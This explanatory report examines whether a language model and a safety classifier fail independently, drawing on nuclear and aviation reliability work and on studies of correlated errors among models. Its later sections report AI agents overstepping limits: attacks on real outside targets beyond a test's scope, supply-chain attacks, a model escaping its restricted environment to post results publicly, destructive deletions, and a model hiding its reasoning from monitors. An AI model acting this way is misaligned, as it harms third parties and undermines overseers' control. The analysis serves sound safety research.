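Karne did not retrain the activation probes, whose misses were most closely tied to Gemma's answers. No one attacked the retrained guards either, so it is unknown how long the improvement would last against people looking for new wording to evade them.

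## What safety engineering learned about independent checkers

In Yang's tests, a list of fixed rules complemented a language model better than a second language model did. Engineers who build nuclear plants and aircraft have worked on the same problem since the 1970s, because they also pair a system too complex to trust with a second one. Their work contains the best argument for a simple checker, as well as good reasons to doubt that two systems will fail independently just because different people built them.

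### The case for simplicity

Tony Hoare said in his Turing Award lecture, quoted in Essence of Software, that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious deficiencies. A large language model is the second kind. People can inspect a small system completely and can sometimes prove mathematically that it meets its specification.

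Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust, and related a program's reliability to its complexity and the resources available to build it. Resources matter because a team that writes three versions of a complex program has a third of the time for each. Sha proposed using simplicity to control complexity, so that a system can recover when its complex part goes wrong.

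The main example in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) is a pair of this kind at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands, where a demand is an event that calls for a shutdown. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut the reactor down alone. A chatbot with a classifier has the same arrangement, since a refusal by the model or a block by the classifier is enough to stop a harmful answer.

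### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby ask for a different kind of claim about each system, or channel. For the complex channel A, they use the probability *p_A* that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. For the simple channel B, they use the probability *p_B* that it is imperfect, where "perfect" means that it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. They prove that

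P(system fails) ≤ *p_A* × *p_B*.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so B must be imperfect.
2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail, so the proof assumes the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. B's imperfection is a permanent fact about B. It gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

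If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Engineers can't multiply like this for two ordinary channels. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair will usually fail together more than once in a million, because the same demands may be difficult for both. The bound of one in 100,000 avoids this problem because B, if perfect, handles the difficult demands too.

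In practice, assessors have to estimate the two probabilities, and one discovery can change both estimates. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that some fault affects both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) *p_A* *p_B*.

They suggest one in 100,000 for *C*, which raises the bound in the example to about two in 100,000. British guidance for civil nuclear systems also recommends one in 100,000 as the limit for claims about common faults. Improving the channels can't bring the bound below *C*.

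### Why a learned classifier doesn't qualify

The bound is useful only if B might be perfect. A single failure in final testing rules that out, and Littlewood and Rushby say the developers must then replace the whole channel. For every kind of safety classifier described so far, testers have found harmful requests that get past it. For a classifier, *p_B* is therefore 1, and the bound shows only that the guarded system leaks no more often than the model alone.

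A classifier can still help a great deal, as Anthropic's did, but a developer has to measure that benefit because it can't be calculated from this theorem. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". A classifier that misses several percent of attacks isn't close to quasi-perfect either.

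Proving a checker perfect also requires a precise statement of what it must detect, and nobody has one for harm. A checker that perfectly meets the wrong specification can still fail. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines flight in May 1997 on which a monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The plane stalled and did roll that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover.

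Yang's text-matching rules have the same limitation. Someone could probably prove that the software matches exactly the patterns on its list, but it would still miss any dangerous action that fits none of them. How well a rule tracks the real danger varies from case to case, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a question of reliability, where the claim of perfection doesn't apply.

The theorem also assumes that demands arrive at random. Demands on a reactor's protection system aren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses, but jailbreaks are. Once attackers start looking for flaws in B, those flaws influence which inputs arrive, and the third step of the proof no longer holds.

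Two channels can also share a part that fails. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel pumps, and the system had put the "healthiest" one in charge, but that computer could no longer send its commands. A separate component monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed, and the system's faulty test showed that they hadn't. Safeguards can fail in the same way when a first stage that uses little compute determines whether a request reaches the better classifier. Activation probes share even more with the model they guard, because their input is the model's internal state.

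False alarms need the same scrutiny, because adding a monitor creates a new risk when nothing else can raise an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby think a one-in-1,000 chance of imperfection would be good enough for misses. For false alarms, they would want about one in a million, unless the consequences are mild or testing shows that false alarms are rare. Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model makes the consequences of a false alarm milder.

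The parts of an AI system that come closest to a possibly perfect channel are those that don't judge content, such as permissions. An AI agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, however the request is worded, and engineers can check a permission much more thoroughly than a classifier. There are fewer opportunities to use such controls on a chatbot's answers, because harmful and harmless text go through the same output.

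### Twenty-seven versions of one program

When both safeguards can fail, a developer needs to know how often they fail together. In N-version programming, an idea from the late 1970s, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method relied on the optimistic assumption that the versions would rarely fail together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the cost of writing several versions was a major obstacle, and language models have revived interest by making programs cheap to write.

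The method works best if the versions fail independently. That assumption came from hardware, where spare parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study, cautions that independence doesn't automatically follow for software, whose faults are design mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one set of requirements. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then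 ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 0.07% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

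The programmers made similar mistakes without any contact with each other. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. One program with this fault failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs. The preliminary analysis found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

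Extra versions still helped. In figures Knight and Leveson published later, a vote among three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, a 17-fold improvement over a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after the experiment first appeared. The reply quotes the critics at length, but Knight and Leveson chose the quotations.

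Avizienis blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In a later UCLA study, six teams removed 82 faults from their programs before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because voting compares outputs. In their own experiment, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, caused failures on the same input. The UCLA team had not published failure rates or, as far as Knight and Leveson could find, tested for independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long, compared with six for Knight and Leveson's, and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

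Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make the same error, since any other failure shows up as a disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. Joseph's point is good for systems that can stop safely. For example, two programs controlled the railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red. His point doesn't help much with chatbots, because when a model answers a harmful request and the classifier passes it, there is no disagreement to detect.

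The strongest part of the reply is a replication. NASA had organised the writing of 20 programs at four universities, using a method close to UCLA's. A group led by NASA's Dave Eckhardt ran them on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The group included John Kelly, another of the critics. This makes it hard to blame the original result on careless methods. But both experiments used students, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs.

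Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming independence where reliability must be extremely high. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure. Developers of safety classifiers have less excuse for assuming independence than aircraft engineers had, because the joint failures they need to measure are common enough to count. In Karne's tests, Gemma and the best guard model both failed on 152 of 647 indirectly worded requests.

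### Why separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors work entirely separately. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. A high θ means a difficult input. Pick two programmers at random. On input *x*, each program fails with probability θ(*x*), and because the choices are independent, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

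P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So if difficulty varies, separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if they share no code, training or mistaken idea.

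Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.001. The average failure rate is

E[θ] = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0509,

so independence predicts that two programs fail together on 0.0509², or about 0.26%, of inputs. The true figure is

E[θ²] = 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5%, nearly ten times as high. When the first program fails, the input is almost certainly one of the hard ones, so the second program has a 49% chance of failing too, compared with its usual 5%.

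This problem remains even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. The average version fails on only 0.02% of inputs. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough for a voting system to fail less than once in a billion runs, but under the model it takes 17. Majority voting can even backfire when most programmers get an input wrong, because adding versions then makes a wrong majority more likely.

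For chatbots, the difficult inputs are harmful requests that most safeguards miss, such as the indirectly worded ones in Karne's tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated attack on an undefended Vicuna showed the same effect.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an average over all the pairs of programs that people might write. Two particular programs can do much better than that average, and may even fail on entirely different inputs. The formula therefore can't predict how often a given model and classifier will fail together, but it does show that independent failure is the wrong default assumption when both come from similar development processes.

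### Choosing a different method

Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. The probability that both versions fail becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

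A covariance has replaced the variance and, unlike a variance, it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, versions built by the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Two versions built by the same method can't do this on average, even if their developers work completely separately.

The next table continues the example. Only the second checker changes from row to row, and the first always finds the same 10% of inputs hard. In the first four rows, the second checker also has a 50% chance of failing on the 10% of inputs it finds hard and a 0.1% chance on the rest. In the last row, it fails on 1% of the inputs the first checker finds hard and 20% of the others.

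| Second checker | Its own failure rate (%) | Joint failures per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the same inputs hard | 5.1 | 250 |
| Shares half of its hard inputs with the first | 5.1 | 126 |
| Has hard inputs unrelated to the first's | 5.1 | 26 |
| Has no hard inputs in common with the first | 5.1 | 1 |
| Is worse overall but good on the first's hard inputs | 18.1 | 7 |

The checker in the last row fails more than three times as often as the one in the first row, but the pair that includes it lets through less than a thirtieth as many inputs. A second checker that shares half of the first's hard inputs gives about half the benefit of one that shares none.

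Mixing methods is a reasonable choice even for a developer who doesn't know the covariance. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative,

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ ½(E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]).

The right-hand side is the average joint failure rate of two pairs, one with both versions built by method A and the other with both built by method B. A developer with no reason to prefer either method therefore expects a mixed pair to do at least as well as two versions built by the same method. The guarantee doesn't apply when one method is known to be much worse, because two versions built by the better method may then fail together less often than a mixed pair.

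Yang's rules and language model are a real example of a covariance near zero, since they failed together about as often as independence predicts.

By this standard, the value of a second checker depends on which inputs it finds hard. Using a different developer or a separate network helps only if it changes which inputs those are. Littlewood and Rushby note that engineers typically don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it. For a chatbot, a developer can instead compare candidate classifiers by their recall on harmful requests that the chatbot answered. The result holds only for requests like those in the test.

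## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A developer who wants a second checker with different weaknesses can easily get a language model from another company. But using one may not count as a different method, because companies train their models on much the same public text and in similar ways. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes, though mostly on exam questions, reasoning tasks and code.

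### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy are both right on only 25%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with the measure

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

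A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracy would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

Suppose that two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions, and they would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or 1.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer to 85 questions,

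κ = (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.57.

Two models that each get 95 of 100 questions right and agree on 92 have a κ of only about 0.17, because they would agree on 90.3% by chance.

An older version of this measure counted any two wrong answers as agreement, while Goel and colleagues count only identical wrong answers. Their full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it doesn't treat two models that narrowly prefer different options as disagreeing completely.

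### Judges and the models they resemble

Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' written answers to hard exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

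All nine judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Some of this preference is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation between similarity and marks from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained statistically significant for every judge. A likely reason is that a judge with a false belief accepts the same false belief in another model's answer. The study can't prove this, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse.

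Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend across more than 350 models. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 of the models, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but accurate models shared many errors even without such links. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same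 answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Exam writers make some wrong options tempting, so unrelated people would often pick the same one too. Some answer keys may also be wrong, and if two models both answer such a question correctly, they count as sharing an error. This would distort the results most for the best models, since they make few real errors.

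### What a panel of models is worth

If errors overlap this much, adding more models to a panel brings little new information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

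*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine models were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one, and the panel's majority vote was hardly better than its best member.

Kohli found that item difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer categories. Alotaibi and Ahmed could explain most of the correlation between safeguards on Vicuna by the requests' difficulty, but they measured difficulty differently. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about an item, while Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it by how readily the unprotected model gave harmful answers. Language models can share mistakes on items that people find easy, and those items would still count as difficult in Eckhardt and Lee's variance formula.

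Recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. With accuracy that low, some of the shared errors may be cases where the reference label is debatable.

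On the general set, the correlation between the errors of a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07. A judge that guessed at random would also have uncorrelated errors and would add nothing, so low correlation alone is not a reason to pair a large model with a small checker. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier models, majority-vote accuracy on the safety pairs rose from 67.3% to 71.3%, about the average accuracy of the three models from different companies. On the general set, those three on their own scored 93.3%, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

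*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more checkers all fail together. Suppose that three checkers each miss half of the harmful requests, and that every pair of them has uncorrelated misses. The share of requests that gets past all three could still be 12.5%, 0% or 25%. It is 12.5% if all three checkers are fully independent. It is 0% if the third checker misses a request exactly when only one of the other two does, and 25% if the third misses a request exactly when the other two both miss it or both catch it.

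Chen also measured this with 67 models on competition mathematics. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The count is small, but the gap suggests that a developer with several safeguards should measure directly how often they all fail together.

A safety system that blocks whatever any checker flags has an advantage over a panel that votes, because only one checker needs to be right about a harmful request. A voting panel can choose a wrong answer even when some of its models are right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Blocking on any single flag also causes more false alarms, as Karne found with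 pairs of monitors.

### What a second reviewer finds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compares a second review by the same model with a review by a different one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each. The reviewers were Claude in a new session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

Song measured overlap as the number of errors that two reviews both found, divided by the number that at least one of them found. Two separate Claude reviews had an average overlap of 52.2%. The overlap was 46.1% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% between Claude and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash. Changing the model therefore moderately changed which errors the review found.

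In the main comparison, a Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. Together they found 85, or 56.7%, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. The improvement may be partly because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. Song could compare the Claude and GPT-5.4 pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on 29 works, which had 145 errors. The pair with both models found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that chance could explain.

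The overlap leaves out the errors that both reviewers miss, which are the ones that reach the user. It would have been the same 35 out of 85 whether the works contained 85 errors or 1,000. In the main comparison, both reviewers missed 65 errors. If their misses had been unrelated, that number would have been about 54, so the two models shared some blind spots.

A low overlap can also mean that one reviewer finds few errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% of the errors per review, compared with 27% for Claude, and this alone tends to reduce the overlap. The measure also excludes false alarms. Around two thirds of the reviewers' findings matched no planted error, though some of these may have been real flaws.

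Song acknowledges weaknesses in the data. The Claude reviews survive only as transcribed records, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain. The program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted what Claude found. It is plausible that a second model finds some different errors, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

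### Why repeated checks reach a ceiling

Developers can also run many checks in a row and release an answer only if it passes all of them. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows that this has a limit if the checks share a blind spot. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct before any checking, and let *b* be the share of wrong answers that no check ever catches. Even if the checks never reject a correct answer and eventually catch every other error,

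accuracy of released answers ≤ *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With *p* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, 1,000 answers include 800 correct and 200 wrong ones, and 60 of the wrong ones pass every check. The accuracy of the answers that pass therefore can't exceed 800/860, or about 93%, however many checks the developer adds.

The next table shows how misleading the first check's catch rate can be. Each check catches half of the catchable errors that reach it, so the first one catches 70 of the 200 errors, or 35%. The last column shows what a developer would predict by assuming that every later check also catches 35% of the errors that reach it.

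| Number of checks | Wrong answers left | Actual accuracy (%) | Predicted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 95 | 89.4 | 90.4 |
| 5 | 64 | 92.6 | 97.2 |
| 10 | 60 | 93.0 | 99.7 |

The prediction fails because each check removes the errors that are easy to catch, so the next check misses a larger proportion of the remaining errors than it would of typical ones.

Adding more checks can lower accuracy if the checks sometimes reject correct answers. In an example where half the answers are correct to begin with, Han calculates that accuracy peaks at about 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after 20. By then the checks are removing correct answers faster than the remaining wrong ones.

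Han's theory assumes that all the checks are equivalent, like repeated runs of one model or several closely related models. A different kind of check can raise the ceiling by catching errors that the others never catch. If it caught 30 of the 60 such errors in the example, the ceiling would rise to 800/830, or about 96%.

*b* is hard to measure because an error that a checker misses 97% of the time looks much like one it always misses. In Han's simulations, five repeated checks per error could hardly distinguish the two, but 50 could. Han has tested the theory only on simulated data, so the 30% in the example is illustrative, not an estimate for any real checker.

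### What carries over to safety classifiers

On the HELM leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. This doesn't mean that a classifier will miss 60% of the harmful requests a model answers. A safety classifier usually has two labels, so two classifiers that both mislabel a request always choose the same wrong label. The more relevant measure is how often both are wrong. With two labels, κ does measure shared errors, but it counts shared false alarms as well as shared misses, and only shared misses let harmful content through.

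A model that answers a harmful request may still have recognized it as harmful, as the results for Mistral-7B showed. Studies of exam questions measure shared gaps in knowledge or reasoning, so they are better evidence of whether two classifiers will fail together than of whether a classifier will miss the same requests that the guarded model fails to refuse.

Han's ceiling applies more directly to safety classifiers. If a classifier always misses 30% of the harmful requests that a model answers, running it again won't catch them. The real danger may be greater, because an attacker who finds one kind of request that the classifier misses can keep using it.

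Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, a study of Jev, a commercial classifier that returns only a probability of harm. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers in WildGuard's test set. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors were independent of Jev's, each would have missed three or four. The three classifiers come from different developers, as did many of the guards that missed the same prompts in Young's test.

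Stronger models may not fix this. In another sample, Jev confidently passed 10 answers that people labelled harmful, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5.5 caught more than one of them. However, the two human annotators often disagreed, and they did not both independently call any of the 10 answers harmful. The models may have missed some of these answers because the line between harmful and harmless is unclear to people too.

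Language models don't all give harmful answers to the same prompts. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 509 of 6,000 prompts got a harmful answer from at least one of several open models, and 159 of these got one from only one model. Another 43 got harmful answers from all three Gemma models but from no model in another family. A developer therefore can't assume that a classifier that works well with one model will catch the prompts that another model answers harmfully.

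Developers can also create a shared blind spot by using a classifier to train the model it will later guard. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to give answers that Jev considered harmless, and used a second classifier to measure the harm that Jev missed. In the main run, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful prompts. But in most runs the harm that Jev could detect fell faster, so if the developer then used Jev as the guard, it would catch a smaller share of the harmful answers than before the training.

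The results were less reassuring when WildGuard supplied the training signal. Measured by one of the two reference classifiers, the harm WildGuard missed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers in one of two runs, while the other classifier showed no clear change. Most of the answers behind the rise began with a refusal but then gave the harmful content, a pattern that Feng and colleagues had found WildGuard tends to overlook. No person checked these answers, so the evidence is tentative, but it is a good reason to guard a model with a different classifier from the one used to train it.

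## Harms outside the classifier's remit

Choosing a different classifier can reduce shared blind spots, but it doesn't help with harms that the classifier's rules don't cover. This matters most for the replacement version of the claim, in which a developer omits alignment training. Fable 5's launch classifiers, for example, covered only a few domains. Alignment training also affects whether a model deceives its user, how carefully it handles ambiguous instructions, and what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

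If a classifier's rules omit a subject, a developer can add it. Harm that occurs without a harmful request is harder to address, and AI agents caused several such incidents in 2026. OpenAI now treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as separate risks, and wants safeguards against both.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that agents had gone beyond the scope of its hacking tests in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempted attack on real people outside the test. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use that access.

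The institute then built a simulation to measure how often this happens. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every system, so the agents couldn't reach anything real. The instructions listed the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet.

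A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed an attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on fewer scenarios. The rates could be too low because some runs reached their limit partway through an attack. They could also be too high because Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real, which Souly and colleagues think may have driven some of the behaviour.

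OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be true because the institute wrote scenarios likely to provoke an attack, while OpenAI replayed everyday work. A good average on everyday work is therefore weak evidence about what a model does when it can't complete a task by permitted means.

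### What a request classifier could have caught

In the institute's simulation, the user asked for a security exercise against a named target, and Souly and colleagues ran each scenario five times. A classifier that receives only the request would get the same input in all five runs, so it would flag all of them or none, even if only two ended in an attack. Within one scenario, its recall therefore equals its false positive rate, which is no better than guessing. Across scenarios, it could do a little better by learning which exercises tend to go wrong.

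A strict enough classifier would have prevented the attacks by blocking the exercises, but this would have made the model useless to the security professionals who need it. Unrequested actions also happen in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was asked to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only on Slack. Nothing in that request would have justified flagging it. But the benchmark's instructions called for posting the results publicly on GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted them there.

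A classifier that also processes the model's output has more information to use. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's cyber safeguards would probably have blocked much of what Astra did. The blogger Simon Willison found the July attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the institute had switched off the classifiers and left internet access on. These tests show alignment training failing on its own, so they are an argument for adding a classifier rather than evidence that classifiers fail.

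Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Such an instruction works only on a model trained to follow instructions, so the drop also shows what alignment training contributes.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always got an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A classifier that looked for signs of the user's approval might have made the same mistake.

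### Recognising harm and acting anyway

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the July attack. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before a key step, giving it a summary of its work so far and added evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such additions, the model continued the attack in every sample. Yet when asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model continued in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested often showed the same gap between answers and actions, although for some of them it depended on how the researchers worded the question.

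Like the similar gap in Mistral-7B, this gap is a good argument for a separate check, because a second copy of Mythos 5, asked only whether the next step was in scope, might have stopped the attack. But a copy that received the original summary would probably have approved the attack, since the model needed about four additions to the summary before it was right more often than wrong.

A checker can also go wrong by accepting the agent's own explanation. Mythos 5 often wrote, on poor grounds, that its target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic analyzed an earlier incident and concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify its actions. Monitors that read a model's reasoning face a further difficulty with Astra, which OpenAI found had become better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning,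 according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Withholding the agent's reasoning from the checker avoids this problem, but the checker still depends on its other information. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models acted on real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access. A checker with the same instructions would have started from the same false premise.

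### Checking each action before it runs

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a classifier of this kind in its auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, before each action runs, the classifier checks it for destructive steps such as mass deletion of files. Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in a way the user had not intended.

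The classifier works in two stages. gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's measurements, which are unusual in giving both kinds of error.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from real use | wrongly blocked | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| 52 real overeager actions | missed | 6.6 | 17 |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | missed | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 real cases, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

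A low false alarm rate per action can still interrupt many sessions. If an agent takes 200 actions and each harmless one has an independent 0.4% chance of a block, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

At the first stage's 8.5%, ten actions would pass that figure, so Anthropic couldn't simply keep the first stage and its lower miss rate.

An outside test had much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment with 253 actions, in which researchers deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and 89 of the 111 permitted ones (80%), so it didn't distinguish between them.

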